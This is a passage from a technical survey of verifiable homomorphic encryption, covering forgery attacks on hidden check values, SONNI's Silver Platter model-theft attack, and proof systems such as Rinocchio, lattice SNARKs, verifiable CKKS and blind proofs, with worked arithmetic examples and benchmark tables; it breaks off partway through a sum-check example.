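The client could detect the forgery when it is written out like this, because squaring a line gives three coefficients and the client could reject anything longer. With a 56-bit prime, the exponents would be around 2⁵⁵ or more, so the server couldn't send a full list of coefficients. Re-quadratization removes this obstacle, because the server can build the high power by repeated squaring and have the client shorten the polynomial along the way. Shortening is meant to preserve the values at 0 and at α, which are the only values the forgery depends on. The server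 has to request more of these conversions than the honest computation needs, so a client that counts them could notice.

### Does the fear of getting caught help?

Chatel and colleagues designed VERITAS for a covert adversary, which they call malicious but rational. This assumption helps only where a forgery can fail the check, because a server that can always pass has no reason not to cheat. It therefore doesn't protect replication encoding if the server has the key for rotation by one place, and it doesn't protect polynomial encoding with re-quadratization unless the client counts the conversions.

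It does help with two related schemes. In one, a variant of replication encoding, the client uses several secret keys, which makes it harder for the server to compute across slots. Cheon and Jang show that the server can forge results there too, but it risks being caught.

The other scheme, by Albrecht and colleagues, is a verifiable oblivious pseudorandom function. It lets a client get the output of the server's keyed function on a private input and check that the server used the right key. The client sends several encrypted copies of each input, mixed with points whose answers it already knows. The designers proposed parameters for 80-bit security, meaning a forger should need around 2⁸⁰ attempts. The attack by Cheon and Jang reduces this to at most 10 bits, or about a thousand attempts.

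Larger parameters repair this scheme, because its attacker still depends on luck. Cheon and Jang give two sets:

| Inputs in a batch | Known points | Copies of each input | Ciphertexts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28,440 | 80 | 6 | 170,720 |
| 189 | 80 | 10 | 1,970 |

A server that tries to forge an output by guessing must pick out all the copies of some input and nothing else. Its chance of doing so is about one in 2⁸⁰ for both sets. The larger batch needs about six ciphertexts per input and the smaller one needs more than ten, but few clients have 28,440 inputs to submit at once.

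Replication encoding is still in use. *Verifiable computations for dynamic encrypted control* (2026) adapts it to a feedback controller that runs under encryption on a cloud server, mixing known "challenge" measurements with the real ones. This could be a reasonable choice if the encryption does not support long chains of multiplications, since each update of a linear controller needs only a few. If the server can bootstrap and rotate freely, the same forgery becomes a concern.

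### Returning the model instead of the prediction

In the attacks so far, the server deceives the client. In *SONNI* (2025), Sperling and Kulkarni consider a server that works with the client against the model's owner. The owner rents the server and encrypts the weights so the server can't read them. The client encrypts its record under a different key. Multi-key encryption lets the server combine the encrypted weights and record, and the client and the owner must then cooperate to decrypt the result.

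The owner helps decrypt the prediction without seeing it, because the prediction is private. A dishonest server can therefore return the encrypted weights instead. The ciphertext looks ordinary, so the owner does its part of the decryption, and the client reads the weights. The server can repeat this until the client has the whole model. Sperling and Kulkarni call this the Silver Platter attack. It resembles the theft of classifier weights described in *HE-OFT*.

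The owner could look at the result before passing it on, but then it would learn the client's prediction and perhaps be able to reconstruct the record. SONNI instead lets the owner check a few secret slots:

1. The client encrypts its record and leaves some slots empty.
2. The owner fills the empty slots with random numbers y and shuffles the slots. It also makes up a random function g of the same form as its model f, and shuffles the weights of both to match.
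3. The server computes f on the client's slots and g on the check slots, without knowing which are which.
4. The owner multiplies every slot of the result by a secret random number and helps the client decrypt this masked version.
5. The client rounds the masked check values and sends the owner a hash, a short fingerprint, of them.
6. If the hash matches the owner's own calculation, the owner reveals the random numbers and the client unmasks its prediction. Otherwise the owner stops.

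The owner never sees the prediction, and the client can't unmask anything until the check has passed. SONNI has to round because it uses CKKS, whose answers are slightly inexact. Rounding can still cause false alarms, since 2.499 and 2.501 round to different whole numbers and so produce entirely different hashes. Sperling and Kulkarni choose wide rounding intervals to make these false alarms rarer.

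### How much two check slots protect

If d slots hold the client's data and m slots hold check values, Sperling and Kulkarni bound the chance of stealing k weights unnoticed by

(d / (d + m))ᵏ,

plus the negligible chance of breaking the encryption or the hash. Their main example has two check slots among 1,024 and a model with 32,768 weights. A thief does best by taking one weight per request, and the chance of getting them all without being caught is

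(1022/1024)³²⁷⁶⁸ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻²⁸.

Two of the ciphertext's 1,024 slots (about 0.2%) are check slots, so each theft has a 1 in 512 chance of hitting one. On average, a thief takes 511 weights before the first detection, about 1.6% of the model. This calculation assumes that the thief wants every weight and stops at the first alarm.

Whether the theft of 511 weights matters depends on which ones they are. The last layer of the fraud detector has 64 × 2 = 128 weights, not counting biases, and a thief could take all of them, one at a time, with a 78% chance of never triggering an alarm. A faster method is to put weights into half the slots of a single result, which would yield 512 weights at once and pass the check about a quarter of the time.

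The check values protect the model only if the owner cuts off the client or the server after the first few failures. If the owner cancels only the request that failed, the thief can carry on and would need about 32,832 requests to collect the whole model, setting off about 64 alarms. An owner may hesitate to cut off a client or server, however, because an accidental fault or a rounding error can also cause a mismatch.

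With 32 check slots, an attempt to steal ten weights succeeds 72% of the time, and an attempt to steal 128 succeeds about 1% of the time. Sperling and Kulkarni accept that a few weights may leak, because losing them does the owner little harm. For owners who disagree, they suggest using half the slots for checks. The chance of stealing ten weights in one request then falls below one in a thousand, but the ciphertext holds only half as much client data.

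### Can the server do better than guess?

The bound assumes that the server can only guess where the check slots are, which looks doubtful after Cheon and Jang's attacks. Their method doesn't carry over directly, because SONNI's check slots contain no repeated values and CKKS has no counterpart to Fermat's theorem. But in the Silver Platter attack, the client colludes with the server and can choose its own input to make the check slots stand out.

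A variation that nobody seems to have tested would start with the client sending a record of all zeros. After the owner has added a check value of 0.6 and shuffled, four of the slots might hold (0, 0.6, 0, 0). The server computes (1 − y²)³² in every slot. A zero gives 1, while 0.6 gives 0.64³², which is less than one millionth. The result is an encrypted marker vector, approximately (1, 0, 1, 1), which the server uses to put weights into the client's slots and leave the honest result in the check slot.

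If check results come back in the same slots as the check inputs, as the protocol's notation suggests, the owner would find nothing wrong and the number of check slots would hardly matter. The server would need about seven successive multiplications to carry out the attack, which may exceed the levels available, and higher powers for check values close to zero. The attack may therefore not work with every choice of parameters, but the theorem's bound doesn't account for it.

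Reusing the shuffle creates another weakness. The client has to know which slots hold check values to calculate the hash, and it can tell the server. To keep the next request safe, the owner has to choose new positions, then shuffle the weights to match and encrypt them again. Sperling and Kulkarni measure the protocol's overhead in slots and give no running times, so it is unclear how long this would take for a large model.

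If the client never sends its check secret to the server, the server has no hidden value to locate. In *Maverick*, the client draws a random check vector only after the answer has arrived. Suppose the server had to multiply a matrix with rows (8, 7) and (3, 2) by the vector (3, 1), and returned (31, 11). The client then picks the check vector (2, 5). Combining the matrix rows with these weights gives (31, 24), and 31·3 + 24·1 = 117. Combining the numbers in the answer with the same weights gives 2·31 + 5·11 = 117, so the client accepts. The reversed answer (−31, −11) would give −117 and fail, unlike under the blind hash, because this check uses the promised matrix. But the method verifies only one matrix product at a time, and the activation functions between the products need a different check.

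## Proofs that the server's ciphertext operations were correct

The client can use most hidden check values only after decryption. A succinct proof is about the ciphertexts themselves, so the client can check it before decrypting and refuse to decrypt any result whose proof fails.

The server runs the encrypted computation as usual and keeps every intermediate ciphertext. It then proves that it knows ciphertexts leading from the client's input to the returned output, each computed from earlier ones by the agreed operation. The client checks the proof against its own copy of the input ciphertext.

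A client can check a proof in a few milliseconds, but in a 2023 test the server took about 45,000 times as long to produce one as to run the encrypted computation. Most later work tries to reduce this proving time by fitting the proof to the arithmetic that FHE uses.

### Testing a product at a random point

Nearly all these proofs let a client compare two polynomials at a random point instead of comparing all their coefficients. This works because two different polynomials agree at only a few points.

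Suppose the server has to multiply 1 + 2X by 3 + X, with all arithmetic modulo 17. The correct product is 3 + 7X + 2X². To check the server's answer at X = 5, the client evaluates the two factors to get 11 and 8, then multiplies them to get 88, which is 3 modulo 17. The correct product gives 3 + 35 + 50 = 88, so it passes. The false product 3 + 8X + 2X² gives 93, which is 8 modulo 17, so the client rejects it. The two products differ by X, so the false one fails at every point except 0.

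A server that knew the point in advance could cheat by returning 15 + 8X + 2X², which gives 105 at X = 5 and also leaves 3. The client therefore picks the point only after the server has fixed its answer. To save a round of messages, the server can instead calculate the point by hashing its own answer, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform. Any change to the answer then changes the point unpredictably.

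The example is also a small ciphertext multiplication. If (1, 2) and (3, 1) are two ciphertexts, their product is the three-part ciphertext (3, 7, 2), and X takes the place of the secret key in the formula from the first section. Computing the product takes four multiplications of one part by another. The test takes one, plus a few multiplications by the number 5. In real ciphertexts each part is a polynomial with thousands of coefficients, so multiplying it by a single number takes much less computation than multiplying it by another part. Viand and colleagues use this test to let attested hardware send multiplications to a faster, untrusted processor.

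A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros modulo a prime q, so a wrong product passes with probability at most d/q. Here that is 2/17. If the polynomials have 8,192 coefficients, their product has degree at most 16,382, just under 2¹⁴. With a 60-bit prime, the chance of a wrong product passing is at most about

2¹⁴ / 2⁶⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁶,

or one in 70 trillion. That would be enough for a server with a single attempt. Under the Fiat–Shamir transform, however, a server can privately try one false answer after another until it finds one that passes, so designers usually aim for about 2⁻¹²⁸. Three independent points would give 2⁻¹³⁸.

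Multiplication in FHE has one more step. It reduces the product modulo X^N + 1, which means replacing X^N with −1 so that the result has only N coefficients. With N = 2, the product 3 + 7X + 2X² becomes 1 + 7X. At X = 5 this gives 36, which leaves 2 instead of 3, so a direct comparison would reject an honest server. The server therefore also supplies the quotient, which is 2 in this case, and the client tests

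(1 + 2X)(3 + X) = (1 + 7X) + 2·(X² + 1).

At X = 5 the right-hand side is 36 + 52 = 88, as it should be. The server has to fix both the result and the quotient before it learns the point. Otherwise it could pass the check with the false result 1 + 8X by choosing the quotient 9, because 41 + 9·26 = 275 also leaves a remainder of 3.

The quotient would not be needed at points where X² + 1 is zero, such as X = 4 modulo 17. FHE software already evaluates polynomials at such points when it computes the NTT. But there are only N of these points, and a false result can match the correct one at all but one of them. With N = 8,192, testing one of them at random could miss a forgery 8,191 times out of 8,192.

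### From one product to a whole program

To prove a whole program, the server writes an equation for each step. For (a + b)·c·d it introduces an intermediate value u and writes

(a + b)·c = u and u·d = result.

Each equation, or constraint, contains one multiplication and can include sums without requiring more constraints. The proof system combines all the constraints into a single statement about polynomials and tests it at random points.

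The server must not be able to change its polynomials once it knows the point. Some systems use a polynomial commitment, a short fingerprint that ties the server to one polynomial and lets it prove that polynomial's value at any point. Others have the client choose a secret point during setup and encrypt its powers. If the point is 5, the server gets encryptions of 1, 5 and 25. It can evaluate 3 + 7X + 2X² by multiplying these ciphertexts by 3, 7 and 2 respectively and adding the results, without learning the point. This method's security assumes that the server can only add and scale the ciphertexts.

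With encrypted points, only the client can check the proof. Anyone can check a proof based on an ordinary polynomial commitment.

### Why ciphertexts make proofs expensive

Most proof systems compute modulo a single prime of about 254 bits. FHE works on polynomials with thousands of coefficients, modulo a number that software usually splits into primes of 30 to 60 bits. One ciphertext multiplication therefore becomes tens of thousands of small multiplications, and the server has to prove that it took the remainder correctly for each one.

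Suppose the encryption works modulo 5 and the proof system modulo 101. The product 4·3 = 12 should leave a remainder of 2, and the server can write 12 = 2·5 + 2. But it could also claim a remainder of 3 and a quotient of 22, because 22·5 + 3 = 113, which equals 12 modulo 101. To rule this out, the server must prove that the quotient and the remainder each lie in the right range. Range proofs need roughly one constraint for every bit of the number, so they take far more work than the multiplication.

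Using the same modulus for the encryption and the proof system rarely works. Proof systems based on elliptic curves need a large modulus, but a larger modulus weakens the encryption unless the polynomials also get longer. FHE also changes its modulus partway through a computation.

Viand and colleagues reduced the number of range proofs by delaying them. About four 60-bit factors fit into 254 bits, so the server can do several multiplications before taking a remainder, which cuts the number of remainders by a factor of four. Splitting the 60-bit modulus into two 30-bit ones halves the remaining work, so the two changes together reduce it by a factor of eight.

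Ciphertext maintenance adds steps that aren't additions or multiplications. Modulus switching and rescaling divide every coefficient and round the result. For example, dividing 407 by 16 gives 25 with 7 left over, and the server has to prove both that 407 = 25·16 + 7 and that 7 is between 0 and 15. Without the second proof, the server could claim a result of 24 with 23 left over.

Relinearisation is harder to prove because it combines calculations for different primes, which until then were independent and could each have had their own proof. Multiplying the evaluation key directly by c₂, the third part of the ciphertext, would amplify the key's noise because c₂ has huge coefficients. The server therefore breaks c₂ into small pieces, one for each prime, and uses every piece in the calculations for all the other primes. Rotations involve the same procedure.

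In *vFHE: Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Knabenhans, Viand and colleagues (2024) counted about 1.5 billion constraints for a single bootstrapping operation in TFHE and 2.6 billion in the related scheme FHEW. More than 70% come from the NTT. One NTT needs about 180,000 constraints, which implies roughly 6,000 NTTs per TFHE bootstrapping. Typical proof systems run out of memory before handling this many constraints.

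### Hashing the ciphertexts first

Fiore, Nitulescu and Pointcheval published the first succinct proof designed for FHE in 2020. They shrink the ciphertexts, which are polynomials, with a homomorphic hash, a short fingerprint that preserves addition and multiplication. Evaluating a polynomial at a random point is such a hash. For example, at X = 5, the polynomials 1 + 2X and 3 + X become 11 and 8, and multiplying these gives 88, the hash of the polynomials' product. The server can then prove statements about single numbers instead of thousands of coefficients.

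Bois and colleagues extended the method in 2021, but the hash doesn't work with maintenance operations. In *Verifiable FHE via Lattice-based SNARKs* (2024), Atapoor, Baghery and colleagues calculated how much ciphertexts grow when the server has to skip these operations. Each multiplication doubles the number of parts in a ciphertext. It also doubles the length of each part, because this version leaves out the reduction modulo X^N + 1. After five multiplications in a row, a ciphertext is about 1,000 times its normal size.

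The noise grows even faster because each multiplication roughly squares it. If it starts at 3 bits, it reaches 192 bits after six multiplications and 384 after seven, which exceeds a 300-bit modulus. The method therefore suits weighted sums and perhaps one or two square activations.

### Rinocchio and the 2023 measurements

Ganesh, Nitulescu and Soria-Vazquez built Rinocchio, a proof system that works directly on the polynomials FHE uses. It needs no range proofs to imitate a smaller modulus, but its random points have to be chosen more carefully, because a polynomial can have more zeros than its degree when the modulus isn't prime. For example, X² − X has four zeros modulo 15 (0, 1, 6 and 10).

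The usual bound holds again if the points come from an exceptional set, in which the difference between any two points has an inverse. Modulo 15, the set {0, 1, 2} qualifies, and no larger set does, because the smallest prime factor of 15 is 3. With the moduli common in FHE, an exceptional set can have about 2⁶⁰ points. Viand and colleagues considered the resulting security too weak, so they ran the protocol three times for each proof. They also replaced its encoding with one that takes at least 1,000 times less space.

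They then compared several proof systems on a machine with 16 virtual processors. In the largest test, which they call the medium circuit, the server subtracts a private number from the client's encrypted input, squares the result and switches the modulus once. It also adds noise to hide its private number. Without a proof, this takes 0.014 seconds.

| Proof system | One-time setup | Proving | Checking |
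|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | 642 s | 634 s | 0.002 s |
| Rinocchio | 57 s | 443 s | 0.18 s |
| Aurora | None | 5,028 s | 106 s |
| Bulletproofs | None | 8,698 s | 576 s |

At Groth16's ratio, generating a proof for the two-second fraud detector would take about 25 hours, and the computation might not fit in memory. Checking the proof would add little work for the client. Viand and colleagues considered proving times of minutes acceptable for valuable applications where nobody is waiting for an answer.

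The setup for Groth16 uses secret random numbers, and anyone who knew them could forge proofs. This is awkward on a blockchain because the participants aren't known in advance. With FHE, the client and server can generate the setup together once, without either learning those numbers, and reuse it for every query.

Rinocchio's advantage was much larger for a bare ciphertext multiplication, which it proved in 0.32 seconds, compared with 196 seconds for Groth16. But it took 305 seconds on a test that multiplied the client's ciphertext by one private number, added another, and then added noise. Protecting the server's inputs therefore took far longer than the multiplication. Rinocchio's 443-second time for the medium circuit may also understate how long a full proof would take, because Rinocchio can't express rounding, and Atapoor and colleagues say the proof left out the necessary maintenance.

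Knabenhans and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with logistic regression, a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid. The full test has 512 features packed into the slots of one ciphertext. Rinocchio couldn't run it because adding up the slots requires rotations, so it ran only a version with 64 features, each in its own ciphertext, and a simpler sigmoid. The team also released zkOpenFHE, which generates the constraints automatically from a program written for OpenFHE.

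On the smaller version, the server took noticeably less time with Rinocchio than with Groth16, but the client took longer to check the proof. On the full version, VERITAS's hidden check values added far less work than Groth16 did. Knabenhans and colleagues concluded that proofs were still "far from being practical for complex workloads". The client also saved no work in their test, because encrypting the features took more work than computing the answer directly.

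### Proving maintenance one prime at a time

Atapoor and colleagues were the first to implement proofs for several successive ciphertext multiplications with the maintenance between them. They start from the fact that FHE software already splits its large modulus into small primes. Between maintenance steps, the work for each prime is independent, so the server can prove it separately:

1. The server divides the computation into layers, each ending with ciphertext multiplications.
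2. For every layer and every prime, it makes one proof using arithmetic modulo that prime.
3. Where maintenance mixes the primes, it publishes the intermediate values, which become inputs to the next layer's proofs.
4. The client checks all the proofs and makes sure that the published values match from one layer to the next.

This requires a proof system that is secure with 30-bit primes, which elliptic-curve systems are not. Atapoor and colleagues use lattice-based proofs, whose security rests on the same kind of noisy equations as FHE. Small primes still weaken each random-point test. With up to 2²⁰ constraints per proof, a forgery passes one test with probability about 2⁻⁹, so the system uses 15 tests to reduce that probability to 2⁻¹³⁵. With 60-bit primes, four tests would be enough.

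Lattice-based proofs should also withstand quantum computers, unlike Groth16. This matters less for integrity than for encryption, because an attacker could store a ciphertext today and decrypt it in 20 years, but could not forge a prediction that the client has already checked.

Atapoor and colleagues tested a small neural network under BGV, with polynomials of 4,096 coefficients. Proving took 116 seconds with five inputs and 167 seconds with 100, and the client checked the result in 0.6 to 0.9 seconds. The six proofs together cover about 3.1 million constraints and take up 187 kilobytes, a small addition to the ciphertexts. Setup took 30 to 41 minutes and produced an 11.6-gigabyte reference string. They think they could make the string up to six times smaller by reusing one template for similar layers.

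The "three-layered" network includes the inputs as a layer. It has up to 100 inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, so at most 303 weights apart from biases. Each neuron squares its weighted sum. Each slot can hold a different record, so the server may process as many as 4,096 records at once. Checking then takes the client about 0.2 milliseconds per record, whereas an ordinary processor could evaluate 303 weights in about a microsecond.

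Wider networks make outsourcing more worthwhile for the client, because the client's work grows in proportion to the number of neurons in each layer, while the work of computing the network directly grows with the square of that number. Atapoor and colleagues estimate that the client starts to save effort when a network's width exceeds some multiple of its depth squared. They don't give the multiple, and the test network, with three hidden neurons, is too narrow to indicate it.

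A company with a private model would need more protection. The client receives the intermediate ciphertexts and holds the secret key, so it can decrypt every layer's output, which makes the weights much easier to reconstruct. The implementation also leaves out the parts of the proof system that would keep the server's values secret.

Atapoor and colleagues also use a weaker security definition than Viand and colleagues do. Their definition assumes that the attacker never sees decrypted results or learns whether a proof passed, because they judged that covering these cases would make a practical scheme harder to build. Since the client checks these proofs with a secret key, the client should not let the server find out which ones failed.

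### Proofs of TFHE bootstrapping

Atapoor and colleagues say that their method can in theory handle bootstrapping, but they didn't test this. Other researchers have focused on TFHE because its bootstrapping operation can also apply an activation function. A proof of this operation therefore covers the part of a neural network that is hardest for most other methods to handle.

Fast TFHE software often uses floating-point arithmetic, which takes many constraints to express. Zama's *Verifiable FHE Bootstrapping using SNARKs* summarises a way to use plonky2, an existing general-purpose proof system, to prove that a TFHE bootstrapping was done correctly. *HasteBoots: Proving FHE Bootstrapping in Seconds* (2025) instead uses a proof system built for bootstrapping.

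Proving a whole network's operations can take minutes even if each proof takes only seconds. The fraud detector has 128 neurons in its first layer and 64 in its second, so a TFHE version would need 192 bootstrapping operations for their activations. At three seconds per proof, proving them one after another would take almost ten minutes. The weighted sums would also need a proof, but they are much simpler because TFHE only has to scale and add ciphertexts.

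### Verifiable CKKS

In *Verifiable Computation for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Schemes* (CRYPTO 2025), Cascudo, Costache and colleagues presented what they call the first practical proof system for CKKS. They changed the encryption as well as the proof.

Ordinary CKKS software drops one prime from the modulus after every rescaling, so the next operation uses a different polynomial ring. The new version keeps the prime and sets its part of the ciphertext to zero, so the proof can use the same arithmetic throughout.

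Cascudo and colleagues also enlarge the exceptional set. With the usual primes, the NTT breaks a polynomial into single numbers, so 49-bit primes would leave only about 2⁴⁹ suitable points. They choose primes for which the NTT has to stop earlier, at pieces of four coefficients each. This gives about 2¹⁹⁶ points, so one random test is strong enough.

These changes slow the encrypted computation only slightly. With polynomials of 16,384 coefficients and a modulus made of six primes, one CKKS multiplication takes 8.5 milliseconds, compared with 7.2 for a fast conventional implementation. Using pieces of two coefficients would reduce this to 7.4 milliseconds but shrink the exceptional set to about 2⁹⁸ points. These timings do not include the proof.

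For maintenance operations, the server supplies the answers and proves that they are correct, instead of proving each step of the calculation. In a rescaling, it gives the quotient and the remainder, such as 25 and 7 when 407 is divided by 16. In a relinearisation, it gives the small pieces of c₂. Every operation then reduces to arithmetic and range checks.

A GKR-type proof covers the arithmetic. It works backwards from a circuit's output to its inputs, one layer at a time, using tests at random points. Because the server has supplied the intermediate values as extra inputs, the circuit has four layers however deep the neural network is. Cascudo and colleagues say that recent attacks on the Fiat–Shamir transform don't affect their system.

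Range checks are harder for polynomials than for single numbers. A proof can show that a value is permitted by finding it in a table of all permitted values. For polynomials with 32,768 coefficients of 300 bits each, that table would have about 2^(300 × 32,768) entries, a number with almost three million digits. The proof therefore breaks each polynomial into small parts and looks these up in small tables. This is like showing that a number is below 10,000 by checking that it has four digits, each between 0 and 9.

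The main gap is bootstrapping. In a table comparing their system with earlier ones, Cascudo and colleagues tick efficient rescaling and key switching but put a question mark next to efficient bootstrapping. The encrypted language models described in the first section need bootstrapping, although networks that fit within the available levels don't.

The European Research Council is funding VERIFHE, a project that aims to turn this line of research into usable software. According to *Protecting sensitive data from malicious tampering*, a page on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, VERIFHE will produce an open-source library and a demonstration service for machine-learning inference. It grew out of PICOCRYPT, which also supported the CKKS work. CORDIS calls the planned library the first of its kind, but VERITAS and the code that Atapoor and colleagues published in 2024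 preceded it.

### A matrix product that saves the client work

In all the tests so far, encrypting the input and checking the proof took the client more work than computing the answer directly would have. In *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data*, Tremblay Thibault, Walter and Zhang (2026) aimed to change this for one operation, multiplying a public matrix by a private vector. Matrix products make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network.

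They first turn each row of the product into a multiplication of two polynomials. Suppose the matrix row is (2, 3) and the private vector is (4, 5), so the answer should be 2·4 + 3·5 = 23. With N = 2, the client encrypts 4 + 5X, and the server encodes the row as 2 − 3X. Their product is

(2 − 3X)(4 + 5X) = 8 − 2X − 15X²,

which becomes 23 − 2X when X² turns into −1. The constant term is the answer. The row is public, so the server never multiplies two ciphertexts. It only multiplies ciphertexts by known polynomials with small coefficients and adds the results, which requires no relinearisation or rescaling.

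The server then supplies the quotient from the reduction modulo X^N + 1, and both sides evaluate everything at a random point. This turns a statement about polynomials into one about numbers, which standard methods can prove efficiently. The scheme uses a 64-bit prime and polynomials with 1,024 coefficients. If the points were chosen modulo that prime, a forger would have about a 2⁻⁵³ chance of success. To reduce that chance, the scheme draws them from a larger number system built on the prime.

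Proving took 0.6 to 102 seconds, depending on the matrix's size, and the polynomial commitment accounted for more than half of that time. The proofs were 183 to 250 kilobytes and grew very slowly with the matrix. The encrypted input ranged from 16 kilobytes to 8 megabytes, and the encrypted output from 32 kilobytes to 4 megabytes.

For large enough matrices, encrypting, checking and decrypting together took the client less time than multiplying the unencrypted matrix and vector. Tremblay Thibault and colleagues report that this starts when the scheme's two size parameters are 2⁷ and 2⁸, where proving still takes only seconds. They describe their scheme as the first verifiable homomorphic encryption protocol to achieve this at scale. The encryption parameters give about 100 bits of security, somewhat less than the usual 128.

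The group could have sped up the server's work by computing the proof under encryption, but decided against it because such a proof would protect the client's privacy no better than plain FHE does.

### Which layers of a network a proof can cover

Fully connected and convolutional layers both compute weighted sums, so a method that proves matrix products correct can cover both. The methods differ more clearly in how they handle the activation functions between these layers.

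| Approach | Weighted sums | Activation functions | Main obstacle to a deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic hashing | Yes | One or a few squarings | Ciphertexts and noise grow too fast |
| Rinocchio | Yes, but without rotations | One or a few squarings | No relinearisation or rescaling |
| Groth16 with general constraints | Yes | Any polynomial, in principle | Proving time and memory |
| Atapoor and colleagues | Yes | Squarings tested; other polynomials possible | Large setup; bootstrapping untested |
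| Proofs of TFHE bootstrapping | Need a separate proof | Any function of one small number | One proof for each activation |
| Cascudo and colleagues | Yes | Polynomials | No efficient proof of bootstrapping yet |
| Tremblay Thibault and colleagues | Yes, with public weights | None | Client must handle the activations |

A client could use the 2026 matrix scheme for a whole network by computing the activations itself. For the fraud detector, it would encrypt the record, check and decrypt the first layer's sums, apply the activation function, and encrypt the result for the next layer. This would take three rounds instead of one and show the client every layer's output, which does no harm when the weights are public. But the fraud detector's largest matrix is only 82 by 128, far too small for the client to save any work.

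A company that wants to keep its weights secret can't use the scheme in this form. It would need a proof that hides the weights and ties them to a published commitment, and in the 2023 tests most of Rinocchio's proving time was spent protecting just one or two private numbers. For an encrypted language model, the proof would also have to cover repeated bootstrapping under CKKS.

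## Proofs computed under encryption and checked after decryption

Proofs about ciphertext operations take a long time to produce, largely because they have to cover ciphertext maintenance operations, which don't change the message. The server can avoid this by proving a statement about the unencrypted computation, namely that the prediction follows from the record. The server can't read either one, so it has to compute the proof under encryption too. The client receives the encrypted prediction and proof, decrypts both, and checks the proof.

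*Blind zkSNARKs for Private Proof Delegation and Verifiable Computation over Encrypted Data* (Gama, Heydari Beni and colleagues) calls proofs computed under encryption "blind proofs", after blind signatures, which let someone sign a message without seeing it. *How to Prove Statements Obliviously?* (Garg, Goel and Wang, 2024) describes this approach as reversing the order from "SNARK on top of homomorphism" to "homomorphism on top of SNARK".

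### What the server no longer has to prove

Suppose the client encrypts 3 and 4, and the server multiplies them. A proof about ciphertexts covers every operation on their parts, including relinearisation and rescaling after the multiplication, while a blind proof covers only 3·4 = 12. The server can bootstrap the result any number of times because the message stays 12. If a mistake changes the message, the proof no longer matches.

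A proof computed under encryption is about the plaintext computation, so the statement to be proved is much smaller. The fraud detector's weighted sums contain 82·128 + 128·64 + 64·2 = 18,816 multiplications, and its activation functions add some more. By contrast, a proof about ciphertexts needs about 1.5 billion constraints for a single TFHE bootstrapping.

The server has to do the prover's work homomorphically, which is difficult for two reasons. First, proof systems keep forgeries unlikely by computing with large numbers, about 128 to 256 bits according to Gama and colleagues, but FHE works best with small numbers because multiplying by large ones makes the noise grow quickly. Second, the prover's work involves long chains of multiplications, and each multiplication uses up a level. Hashing doesn't have to run under encryption, because the server hashes the ciphertexts themselves for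 the Fiat–Shamir transform.

### From garbled circuits to blind proofs

Gennaro, Gentry and Parno proposed the first solution in 2010. They started from Yao's garbled circuits, in which the client picks two long random labels for every wire of a circuit, one for 0 and one for 1. The server gets one label for each input bit and a table for each gate. It uses these to work out one label for each gate's output, until it has one label for each output bit of the circuit. The client knows which bit each label stands for, and the server can't forge a result because it has never seen the other label for any output bit.

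A garbled circuit is safe for only one input, because the server could learn both labels of a wire from a second input. Gennaro, Gentry and Parno therefore had the client encrypt the labels homomorphically. The server evaluates the garbled circuit under encryption without seeing the labels, so the client can reuse the circuit. The output label serves as the proof, which the client must decrypt before checking. Garg and colleagues point out that this and other early schemes require the client to do as many homomorphic operations as the circuit has gates.

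Garg and colleagues replace the garbled circuit with a succinct proof. For a circuit of n gates, the server does about n·log n homomorphic operations, while the client's work and the proof grow only with the square of log n. Their method adapts FRI, a test of whether a long list of numbers comes from a polynomial of low degree. FRI repeatedly folds the polynomial in half. Take

4 + X + 2X² + 5X³.

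With the random number 2, the server adds twice each odd-numbered coefficient to the one before it and gets 4 + 2·1 = 6 and 2 + 2·5 = 12, or 6 + 12Y. The client can check this fold from two values of the original polynomial, 12 at X = 1 and 0 at X = −1. Half their sum and half their difference are both 6, and 6 + 2·6 = 18, which matches 6 + 12Y at Y = 1. Folding needs only additions and multiplications by known numbers, the easiest operations under encryption.

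*HELIOPOLIS* (Aranha, Costache and colleagues, 2024) implements and measures this test. It represents each 256-bit number by 16 smaller ones in separate ciphertexts. It also rearranges the calculation to reduce its depth, the length of its longest chain of multiplications. For a polynomial with 2¹⁷ coefficients, the standard procedure has a depth of 35, which would require ciphertexts of at least 7 megabytes each. The rearranged version does all the folding at depth 1 and can prepare the list of values at depth 2, but it needs more operations.

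For a polynomial with 2¹¹ coefficients, the server's main phase took 43 minutes on one thread and the client's check took 0.2 seconds. Python code took up most of the client's time, and Aranha and colleagues estimate that optimised software could check up to 100 times faster. But they also estimate that outsourcing saves the client work only above 2¹⁷ coefficients, a size they didn't test. Gama and colleagues add that FRI is only one component of a full proof.

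Aranha and colleagues also show that encryption doesn't make forgery easier. If a server could forge encrypted proofs, someone could generate the keys, run that server and decrypt its messages to forge an ordinary proof, which the underlying proof system rules out. This argument doesn't depend on hiding a check value from the server, so the attacks by Cheon and Jang, which target such values, don't apply.

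A company can keep its model private in *HELIOPOLIS* with some extra steps. When the client decrypts one number from the proof, it sees every other number in the same ciphertext, and these may reveal something about the weights. The server therefore moves the requested numbers into a separate small ciphertext, which also reduces the client's decryption work by a factor of up to 128. It must also add fresh noise, because the old noise depends on the weights. As under Viand and colleagues' definition, the server must still commit to the promised weights.

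Gama and colleagues designed a complete blind proof for computations with up to 2²⁰ (about a million) constraints. They estimate that the server would take about 20 minutes to produce it on a powerful machine. In *Lasagne*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a time of 9.26 hours for a proof of this size with the same method, presumably because they count a single processor core. The *Lasagne* scheme takes 6 to 12 minutes on one core for a circuit with 16 layers and produces a 30-megabyte proof. They tested it on encrypted face recognition.

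### Checking a sum in two rounds

The largest published test used a scheme called Laminate and had 17 billion gates, compared with *Lasagne*'s million. Laminate relies on the GKR protocol, which relies on a method called sum-check.

Suppose a neuron has the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the weights 1, 2, 1 and 2. The server claims that the weighted sum is 1 + 4 + 3 + 8 = 16, with all arithmetic modulo 17. Number the four positions with two bits, so that they become (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The polynomial 1 + 2x + y then gives the inputs, and 1 + y gives the weights. The weighted sum is the sum of

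g(x, y) = (1 + 2x + y)(1 + y)

over the four positions. The client checks it as follows:

1. The server leaves x open and adds up g for y = 0 and y = 1. It sends the result, 5 + 6X.
2. The client adds the values at X = 0 and X = 1. They are 5 and 11, which make 16, as claimed. It then picks a random number, say 3, and calculates 5 + 6·3 = 23, or 6 modulo 17.
3. The server sets x to 3 and sends g(3, Y) = 7 + 8Y + Y².
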